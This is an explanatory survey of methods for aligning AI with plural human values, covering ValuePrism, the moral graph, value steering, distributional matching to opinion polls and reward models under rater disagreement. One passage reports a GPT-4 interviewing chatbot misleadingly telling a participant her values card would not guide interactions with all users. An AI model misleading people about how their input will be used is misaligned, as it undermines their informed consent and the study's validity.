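Kaleido performed worst on relevance. Eighteen people judged whether each of 700 items was relevant to its situation. The correlation between Kaleido's relevance score and the share who said yes was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. This is because Kaleido was trained to distinguish the items GPT-4 had listed for a situation from items it had listed for other situations, so the score mostly estimates what GPT-4 would mention.

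The main objection to ValuePrism is that a model proposed its values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the entries may favour the values of majority groups. They used GPT-4 because it seemed to produce a wider range of considerations than people did, and because paying people to write that many entries would have cost too much. They also checked that Kaleido does not generate justifications for extreme acts. It produced no supporting considerations for ten plainly bad actions and no opposing ones for ten plainly good actions.

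The human checks address part of the objection by showing that most entries are reasonable. But people checking a list can only accept or reject what is on it, unless they make the extra effort to add to it. ValuePrism also doesn't record who holds each value, so it has no reference population. It can show that honesty and kindness both bear on a lie, but not how many people would put kindness first, or who they are. Sorensen also noted, in a comment on the forum LessWrong, that the approach assumes human values are fixed at one point in time.

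### Interviewing people about their choices

Klingefjord and colleagues started instead from people and a narrower definition of a value. They object that single words are too vague to guide a model. In a talk also called *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord pointed out that two people may mean entirely different things by "freedom", and criticised the reliance on such words in the constitution Anthropic was using at the time to train its chatbot Claude.

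The moral graph takes its definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Values are criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. For example, when choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you check that it is open, but you don't care about opening hours for their own sake. You also look for a place where you can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what you cherish in a friendship.

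Klingefjord and colleagues record each value on a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. They give three cards that people might all call "honesty". Someone following the first attends to doubts about the evidence for a claim, someone following the second to whether the listener could misinterpret the words, and someone following the third to whether the words match the speaker's inner sense of truth. Kaleido's list for the white lie would show all three as the single word "honesty".

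They tried the method on 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT:

- a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do;
- a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old who refuses to do homework behave;
- someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 used.

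A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, or about a time the participant had lived by it or a person they admired. It then drafted a card, which the participant could ask it to change. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

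### Deciding which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues then related the cards to one another by asking which values were *wiser*. They did not want to count votes for each value, because they think ranking values by popularity favors the average view and ignores what people learn over time. They define value A as wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This may be because A makes clear what was important about B, or because it balances B with other concerns.

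GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If enough participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

In the parenting case, an arrow runs from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity because participants agreed that both aim at a sense of achievement and that igniting curiosity is the better way to reach it. No arrow connects igniting curiosity with fostering a healthy family environment, because participants regarded these as different goods. A value pluralist such as Isaiah Berlin could accept this part of the method, which leaves some values unranked.

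To choose a value for a given context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, if participants judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A over B also raise D's rank, even if none of those voters compared D with anything. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes wisdom carries over from one comparison to the next, which isn't guaranteed. A might be wiser than B because it adds patience, and D wiser than A because it adds candour, but someone who cared mostly about patience might still prefer A to D.

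The number of votes was also small. Five hundred people reading three stories each gives 1,500 votes, or at most 15 per arrow on average, which is very little evidence that Americans in general support any particular arrow.

### Agreement across the political divide

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues at one point treat this as evidence that people endorsed the wiser value over their own. But participants could think the position was fair and still disagree that the other value was wiser.

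For comparison, the researchers ran two 300-person discussions on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's short statements. Anthropic had used Polis to gather public input for a constitution. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on all the survey questions the researchers considered relevant. The researchers also criticised the statements from Anthropic's exercise, including that the AI "should always do the right thing".

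An earlier account of the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, reports that Republicans and Democrats tended to raise somewhat different values. In many cases, a Republican and a Democrat who had chosen different values both judged a third to be wiser than their own. Only 2 of the 71 potential arrows with enough votes were dropped because people disagreed about the direction. Three-quarters of participants said they had gained respect for the others.

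These results are encouraging, but participants only considered how ChatGPT should talk to someone who is thinking about an abortion, not whether abortion is wrong or should be legal. The institute says that they still held different views about abortion itself. People can agree that a frightened girl needs help thinking through her decision even if they disagree completely about the law.

The method also removes conflict by design. The researchers left out an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the responses were too mixed overall, so the finished graph can't show how much people disagreed. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the method can't resolve disputes in which one side must lose, and suggest settling these by voting or by giving people separate models.

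### Do values reveal needs that opinions hide?

The institute argues that people seem to disagree about values mainly because surveys ask about something else. For instance, the World Values Survey asks people in many countries whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The institute expects people would agree much more if it instead asked what faith or science makes possible in their lives. In the abortion case, someone who says the girl should talk to her local religious leader may think she needs a wise mentor. A person with no religion could agree that she needs one and suggest a different mentor.

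Representing values instead of opinions has some merit, because an opinion often proposes just one way of meeting a need. Only a model that represents the need could suggest another way. It could also detect when the proposed solution would fail, for example because the local religious leader is the girl's father.

But the argument assumes that the opinion is a means to something else, and it may not be. For someone who believes abortion is murder, prohibiting it is not a way of making sure the girl has good advice. The institute concedes in a footnote that a rule does not always have a value beneath it. In such cases, it says, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The graph then contains a value that the participant holds but that does not explain their opinion.

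There is little evidence that values capture people's needs better than opinions do. Participants liked their cards, and those who began with a slogan felt as well represented as everyone else. But most people will probably approve of a sympathetic summary of what they have just said. A better test would give one model a participant's opinion and another the participant's card, then check which model's answers to new questions the participant preferred. Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on the graph, so nobody had seen how a model that followed it would behave. The institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

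Value profiles predicted raters' judgments less accurately than the raters' own past ratings did, so turning judgments into values loses some information. This loss does not refute the institute's position, because predicting what someone will say is different from knowing what they need.

Most participants could also only imagine the needs at stake, since the girl asking about an abortion is the one who has to live with the answer. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and found 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of these conversations. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance.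 This is the closest the trial came to evidence about need, but it follows one value in one scenario, and most of the people with that experience named a different value.

### How far the chatbot shapes the answers

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full. The participant first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own experience, and she described a time she had thought she was pregnant. The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", according to which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

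She accepted the card for Christians only. Encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith, she said, would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, because the project was meant to find values for a single model that everyone could use. She objected again, and the chatbot asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

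The researchers present this conversation as a success because the chatbot got from a slogan to a value, but the card misrepresents her perspective. It omits her belief that abortion kills a child, which was the reason for her answer, and commits her to a religious tolerance that she had rejected twice. The top value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", is even further from what she said, because it emphasises each person's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience. A single interview cannot show how often this happened, but it does show that a participant can reach a card and be counted among the 97% without endorsing the card as written.

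The chatbot's influence extends beyond the interview. If a new card closely matched an existing one, the participant saw the existing card instead of their own. When asked later, 95% said the merged card represented them well. GPT-4 also wrote the stories people voted on, and was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit the method is vulnerable to the model's biases, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to find out would be to write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change in each pair and see whether the votes reverse.

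Participants also saw cards from all three scenarios and selected the ones that would be wise to apply in the scenario they had chosen. They selected cards written for that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other two 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But the cards are supposed to be specific to a context, and a card about homework that applies equally well to the abortion scenario may just be vague.

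### Values as controls on a model's output

By 2026 researchers were using lists of values to control what a model writes. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, do this by changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each word as it processes a text. They collected pairs of texts that differ only in their stance on a value, and calculated the direction in which the activations of the two texts differ. Adding some amount of that direction while the model is writing pushes its text towards the value:

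$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda_V v_V$$

Here $h$ stands for the original activations, $v_V$ is the direction for value $V$, and $\lambda_V$ sets the strength of the push.

VISPA has a pool of 31 values, including tradition, fairness, karma and honour. For each question, a separate model picks the six most relevant values. The steered model then writes a comment for each one, because steering it towards several values at once makes the text unstable. A main model, which can be a closed model such as ChatGPT, then either combines the comments into a single reply that covers them all, uses the one that fits a requested perspective, or estimates how a population would divide.

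Zheng and colleagues tested the combined replies on health questions and measured the share of values on a reference list that each reply covered. VISPA did best with five of the seven main models. With the two Qwen models, a rival method that prompts a model to play different characters did better. With Llama 2 7B, an older open model, VISPA raised coverage from 20.8% to 35.9%. Even VISPA's best score was only 43.8%.

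Choosing relevant values made surprisingly little difference to coverage. With Llama 2 7B, six values picked at random gave 34.0% coverage, almost as much as the six most relevant. With one of the Qwen models, the random values did slightly better. Most of the improvement seems to come from writing several comments from different angles. Relevance mattered more when VISPA estimated how a population would divide.

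Selecting values from a fixed pool can miss relevant considerations. For example, when the question was whether to destroy an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the reference values were protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. A comment on justice might mention property, but none of the chosen values relates directly to the environment.

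Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, studied how precisely values can be controlled. They set each value on a scale from −2 (strongly rejects) to +2 (strongly values), mostly by writing the setting into the prompt. Methods that change the model's activations gave only limited control.

They first had to measure how strongly a text expresses a value. Asking a language model for a score from −10 to 10 worked badly, because different models often disagreed even about whether a text was for or against the value. Kim and colleagues instead asked models to rank texts against each other and worked out a score $\theta$ for each text from many such comparisons. In a comparison of two texts, the probability that text $i$ ranks above text $j$ is

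$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

A judge model scores a new answer by ranking it among texts whose scores are already known. When 25 human evaluators chose between two texts, their choices matched these scores 85.3% of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested 32 values on ten models, most of them from 2025. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot when prompted either to adopt or to reject a value. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 shifted little, especially when prompted to reject a value such as benevolence. Prompts hardly changed how any model expressed some values, such as conformity.

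The value settings also interfered with each other. The effects of similar values added up roughly as expected, but when values were opposed, the models tended to follow one and neglect the other. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the one at +2 dominated, and the negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. This is a serious limitation for representing people, because someone torn between two values holds both strongly.

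For VISPA, two postgraduate volunteers chose which of two replies better reflected pluralistic values. They preferred VISPA's reply to the character-playing method's in 55 of 100 cases, with 30 ties. VALUEFLOW's human evaluators judged how strongly a text expressed a value. Neither judgment shows that people who put tradition first would recognise a text steered towards tradition as their own view, and a caricature of that view could still score +2.

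In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used real people's answers to American survey questions, from a collection called OpinionQA. They used 5% of the data to infer a value profile for each of 22 demographic groups, then asked three models to predict each group's most common answer to other questions. Average accuracy was between 55.7% and 59.1% with the profile, compared with 51.2% to 56.8% when the prompt only named the group. The profiles therefore add some information beyond the group's name. But because Kim and colleagues inferred the values from survey answers, the profiles summarize opinions and leave out any need the survey missed.

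## Opinion surveys: reproducing how a population divides

Kim and colleagues scored their value profiles by how often a model predicted a group's most common answer to a survey question. If 52% of a group says yes and a model predicts 95%, it gets the most common answer right but overstates the yes share by 43 percentage points. Distributional pluralism requires a model to match the share of the group that gives each answer. Opinion polls are the obvious source for these shares, because pollsters have already asked thousands of carefully sampled people the same multiple-choice questions.

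### Turning a model's answers into percentages

Researchers can get percentages from a model by asking the same question many times and counting the answers (repeated sampling), or by asking the model for the shares directly (stated percentages). Ni and colleagues used both methods for raters' labels. Researchers can also use the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues showed models a poll question with lettered options, took the probabilities of those letters, and rescaled them to add up to 1.

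Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable. Option probabilities and repeated sampling measure how the model itself answers, while stated percentages measure what it can report about other people. For example, a model that answers yes every time may still correctly report that 60% of Americans say yes.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared methods on three surveys, using a scale on which 100 is a perfect match. The best models from five families averaged 80 when they stated the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and 64 when they answered each question repeatedly. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers asked each question only five times, so every share calculated from those answers had to be a multiple of 20%.

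### Measuring the distance from a poll

Suppose a poll asks people how worried they are about crime, and two models predict the result.

| | Very | Somewhat | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

*Total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the shares that the two distributions give to answer $y$, then

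$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

For model A this is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2$, and for model B it is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2$. The scores are equal, although model A's prediction shows a fifth of the public as slightly less worried than they are, and model B's shows them as not worried at all.

*Wasserstein distance* takes the order of the options into account. It multiplies each share that has to move by the number of steps it moves and adds up the results, using the moves that give the smallest total. Model A's distance is $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ and model B's is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. Santurkar and colleagues divide by the largest possible distance, here 2, which gives 0.1 and 0.2, and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Their method numbers the options 1, 2, 3, so it assumes that the step from "very" to "somewhat" is as big as the step from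 "somewhat" to "not at all".

Some questions, such as which country is the greatest threat, have answers with no natural order. For these, researchers often use *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, like total variation, does not depend on the order of the answers.

The poll a model is compared with also has errors. According to *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for simulating human behaviour, the international surveys researchers use most have about 1,000 to 1,200 respondents per country. In a simple random sample of 1,000, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100 people, the margin is about 10 points, so a model could differ from the poll by that much without being wrong about the group.

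### Whose opinions the early models matched

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from American polls by the Pew Research Center. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. Every group was closer to the public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

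Models without preference training gave answers closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback gave answers closest to those of people who were liberal, educated and well-off. The raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper had similar characteristics, and very few of them were 65 or older. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, among other groups.

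The tuned model text-davinci-003 was less similar than the untuned davinci to both liberals and very conservative people, but the drop was smaller for liberals. The similarity score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative people.

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates and left out the people who disagreed. Asking models to answer as a member of a particular group usually made their answers slightly more representative of that group, but the improvement was roughly the same for every group, so models still represented some groups better than others.

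GlobalOpinionQA extended this kind of test to other countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compiled its 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, and tested one of Anthropic's models. By default, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) used the questions to compare nine open models before and after preference training. Before preference training, all nine were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, and afterwards they were closer to American opinion. The shifts were modest. Llama, for example, was 0.3 percentage points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion before this training and 4.5 points closer afterwards.

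More recent models' answers also narrowed. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured Jensen–Shannon divergence from GlobalOpinionQA for the raw and finished versions of three open models. It rose from 0.094 in the raw version to 0.270 in the finished version for Gemma 3, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen3 and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama 3.1. Finished versions go through several kinds of tuning, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the increase preference training caused.

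### Correcting the percentages

Some of the error is overconfidence, which researchers can reduce without teaching the model anything about people. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this by changing the *temperature*. A model computes a score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

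A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the options' probabilities more equal without changing which option is most likely. Jo used a very small version of Llama, with 1 billion parameters. Its average Wasserstein distance from OpinionQA was 0.22, and using one well-chosen temperature for all the questions reduced this to 0.17.

Kambhatla and colleagues also left the model unchanged and corrected its predictions. They fitted a regression that estimates the real share of people choosing an option from the share the model predicts. If a model tends to predict 60% when the real share is nearer 30%, the regression lowers such predictions. This improved the match with the real shares in 94.8% of the combinations of survey, model and method they tried, by 16.3% on average. Between one and ten questions with known results were usually enough to fit the regression.

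That average depends heavily on how the percentages were obtained. Repeated sampling improved from 64 to about 85 and stated percentages from 80 to about 85, so the methods that started out worst gained the most. The match also got worse for some groups. For stated percentages, the average match rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. A single regression can't suit both a group whose shares the model exaggerates and a group the model already describes well.

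### Training on survey results

Other researchers train the model itself on how groups divide. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, collected 3,362 questions and about 70,000 results for particular groups in a dataset called SubPOP. The model reads a question and the name of a group, such as people living in the southern United States, and training adjusts it to reduce

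$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a} p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

Here $p_H(a)$ is the share of the group that chose answer $a$, and $p_\theta(a)$ is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is large when many people choose an answer to which the model gives a low probability, so the model can't do well by putting all its probability on the most popular answer.

Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on OpinionQA, whose polls they had kept out of the training data. For reference, predicting equal shares for every option gives an average Wasserstein distance of 0.178. Resampling the real respondents and comparing the new sample with the original gives 0.031, which is about as close as anyone could expect to get. Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 with the best prompt they tried and 0.094 after training, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to 0.031. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model, scored 0.173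 with its best prompt, hardly better than equal shares, and 0.106 after training.

The improvement carried over to a different organisation's survey and to groups not in the training data. For example, SubPOP has no results by age, but training on it closed 45% of Llama 2 7B's gap for age groups, compared with 47% for the groups in the dataset. More data would help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much would bring another model, Mistral 7B, from 0.096 to 0.07.

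Jo trained the small Llama model on 70% of OpinionQA's questions and got an average distance of 0.13 on questions it had not seen. This is lower than the 0.17 from adjusting the temperature, so training did more than make the model less confident. When Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, the match improved on almost every other topic too. Training on politics, for instance, greatly improved the match on questions about trust in institutions.

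For Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable outputs, including opinion questions, chatbot preferences, poems and draws from random number generators. Each training example gives a task description, then several outputs in random order, and the model predicts each output in turn. For the first output it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. As it sees more outputs, it can narrow its predictions, for instance to one person's opinions.

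Sorensen and colleagues compared the models trained with Spectrum Tuning with the raw models on seven datasets that were not in the training data. In 21 comparisons, Spectrum Tuning brought the distribution closer to the real one in 10, made no significant difference in 10 and made it worse in one. The raw models were a strong baseline because they had been trained only to match the distribution of the next word. The researchers also applied the method to the finished chat versions. The average divergence of these versions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same figure as when training started from the raw models, so further training could undo what ordinary tuning had done to the distributions.

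Training a model to match distributions can damage its other abilities. Jo also trained the Llama model on answers from the television quiz *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess what 100 people said when asked, say, to name something people read besides books. The model got somewhat better at predicting the answers but lost much of its creative ability. It left about one story in three unfinished and regularly told jokes without the punchline, probably because the quiz answers had taught it to stop after a few words. Training on OpinionQA left stories and jokes intact but lowered the model's scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo's creative test was informal and used a tiny model, so larger models may cope better. Sorensen and colleagues found that their tuned models kept the general abilities of the raw models but mostly did worse than the chat versions. They suggest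 that developers may need separate models for matching distributions and for chat.

### Right overall and wrong about every group

To show how errors about groups can cancel out, Wu and Bodhwani invent two groups of equal size. In one group 80% favour an option, and in the other 20% do. The model has them the wrong way round. Overall support is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) = 0.5$$

in reality, and $\frac{1}{2}(0.2) + \frac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.5$ according to the model, so the total variation distance for the whole population is 0. For each group separately it is $\frac{1}{2}(|0.8 - 0.2| + |0.2 - 0.8|) = 0.6$.

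This matters whenever someone uses the model to find out who disagrees with whom. For example, a council that used it to predict how shopkeepers and residents view closing a street to cars would correctly expect an even split, but would try to reassure the group that already supported the plan. Someone could detect the error only by checking each group separately, which requires a poll with enough shopkeepers.

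Accuracy about individuals doesn't guarantee an accurate total either. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that better agreement with individual respondents can come with a worse match to the overall distribution. This could happen, for example, if 60% of people say yes and the model has no information that separates them from the rest. If it predicts yes for everyone, it is right about 60% of individuals but puts the overall yes share at 100%. If it predicts yes at random 60% of the time, the overall share is right, but it agrees with only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of individuals. Simulations of named people are meant to get each person right, so they need a separate check before anyone adds up the answers.

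### Flattening and caricature

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models standing in for human participants flatten identity groups, making the members of a group seem more alike than they are. For example, text-davinci-003's answers showed near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden. Other researchers object that models caricature groups by exaggerating the differences between them.

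A model that understates disagreement within groups can exaggerate the differences between them as a result. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. A model that gives every simulated citizen the majority view of their country will predict 100% and 0%. This removes all the disagreement within each country and increases the difference between them from 20 percentage points to 100.

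Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured whether models preserve the differences between countries. For each question, they averaged the countries' answer distributions and used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each country was from that average. They then divided the model's figure by the figure for real people. A result of 100% means the differences are the right size overall. A lower result means the model made countries too similar, and a higher one means it exaggerated their differences.

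Four open models simulated 300 respondents per country, using questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. When the prompt said only that the respondent was born in a country and lived there, the measure of differences was 184% to 501% of its real value. When the prompt gave each respondent a detailed profile of traits, beliefs and habits, it was 14% to 59%. On the values survey, Qwen3.5-27B produced 439% with the first prompt and 27% with the second. The measure grows roughly with the square of the differences, so Qwen's simulated differences were about twice as large as the real ones with the first prompt and about half as large with the second.

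The detailed profiles usually scored best on the standard distances, even though they reduced the differences between countries the most. This could happen because the real differences between countries were small compared with the models' errors. When Chae and colleagues replaced each country's real distribution on the values survey with the average across countries, the error was only 9.3% of the typical model's. Someone choosing a method by its average distance could therefore pick one that erased most of the difference between Kenya and Germany.

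These results don't show that flattening is inherent in language models. Chae and colleagues point out that their detailed profiles drew traits from the same list for every country, which may have made the countries look alike. Their measure also ignores direction, so a model that swapped two countries' opinions could get a perfect score.

The best reply to the charge comes from training on real distributions. Suh and colleagues checked whether their model was using the group named in the prompt or had only moved closer to Americans in general. Among real people, disagreement grows with the difference in education. College graduates, for example, differ more from people who left school early than from people with some college education. Llama 2 7B did not show this pattern when prompted with education levels, but after training on two of the six levels, it showed a similar pattern across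 all six. Training also improved the results fairly evenly across groups, closing between 38% and 54% of the gap for each of the 22 groups in the training data.

This answers part of the charge. A model that predicts how a group divides doesn't have to treat the group's members as identical, and it can learn real differences between groups from data. But Suh and colleagues leave open whether the model would be accurate for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black conservatives, for whom polls have few respondents. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, which they call essentialising. Asking a model to answer as a woman or as a Hispanic person treats that label as the source of the person's opinions, even if the resulting percentages are accurate.

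### Whether a population is the right target

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object to matching opinion distributions even when the match is good. One difficulty is choosing the reference population. Because inequality shapes the opinions that surveys record, an accurate match may also reproduce existing exclusions. Opinions change too, so a model trained on last year's polls will go out of date.

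The need to update is a practical problem that pollsters also face. The objection about inequality depends on what the model is for. If people in a poor district expect little from the city and tell a pollster that they are satisfied with its buses, a model of public opinion should predict that answer. A planner who cuts the district's buses because of the prediction makes a separate and questionable decision. Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting positions by factors such as expertise and equity as well as by how common they are. That may be reasonable, but the output would no longer describe what the population thinks. Santurkar and colleagues likewise offered OpinionQA as a way to examine models, and advised developers against simply maximising the score.

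### Frequencies and reasons

A close match to a poll is weak evidence that a model represents people's reasons for their answers. Kambhatla and colleagues' regression improves the match using only numbers, not the text of the question. Jo's temperature adjustment also improves it without using the text.

Success on new questions is better evidence, because a model that learns from questions about politics and then predicts trust in institutions more accurately must have learned something about which opinions go together. A model could also succeed by remembering poll results, which are published and may be in its training data. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* tested this by asking three models for the published results of a 2022 American survey. All three answered every time that they did not recall them. But a model's report about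 its own memory is not very reliable, and the paper notes that the models could still have seen individual respondents' answers.

A model can know which opinions go together without knowing why people hold them. In one OpinionQA question, 53.8% of respondents said that increasing spending on education should be a top priority for the federal government. Some of them may want poor children to have a fairer chance, and others may want a better-trained workforce. These people might disagree sharply if the government proposed spending the money on a few elite engineering schools, and the 53.8% figure can't be used to estimate how many would be on each side.

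Pollsters already run experiments that give randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. A model that had learned people's reasons should predict how the share choosing each answer differs between versions. Multiple-choice results like those in OpinionQA and SubPOP record only which option people chose, so a model trained on them has no direct way to learn why they chose it.

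## Preference training: what happens when raters disagree

The comparisons that developers use for preference training leave out even more than survey answers do. If one rater slightly prefers answer A and another thinks answer B could get someone hurt, both choose A. The reward model scores the answers without any information about how much each choice mattered to the rater.

### How a reward model handles a split

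Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Kim and colleagues also used to score how strongly texts express a value. If the model gives answers A and B the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share $p$ of them chose A, this means minimising

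$$-p \ln P - (1-p) \ln (1-P)$$

The minimum is at $P = p$, which requires a reward gap of $r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose that, on some scale of benefit, 60% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 10 points. The reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in favour of A, but B is better on average by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ points. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this, because the raters would make the same choices if the majority preferred A by 10 points and the minority preferred B by 1. The gap would still be 0.41, but A would be better on average by 5.6 points. These averages assume that a point means the same for everyone, which many value pluralists would dispute.

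The same gap would result if every rater found the two answers almost equally good and picked A 60% of the time. The reward model cannot distinguish this near-indifference from strong disagreement.

The next stage of training can make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is narrow. Developers adjust the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the optimal model gives A $1.5^{1/\beta}$ times as often as B. At $\beta = 1$, it would give A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so it would give A about 98% of the time.

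### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the chatbot for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

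With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher reward to the one most raters prefer. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks them by Borda count, which here is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any reward.

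A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won, so the result depends on which other answers the developers happened to include. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

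Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. Ordinary carelessness by raters may therefore do little harm to the ranking. The ranking can go wrong for answers like the one about the Pell Grant, which matter enormously to a few people. The researchers also proved that no method that learns only from comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, because two situations with opposite averages can produce identical data, as in the 60/40 example. They warn that even if developers could measure how strongly people feel, catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

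### Predicting a spread of rewards

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version the model gives each answer an average reward $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the reward scale into levels and gives each level a probability.

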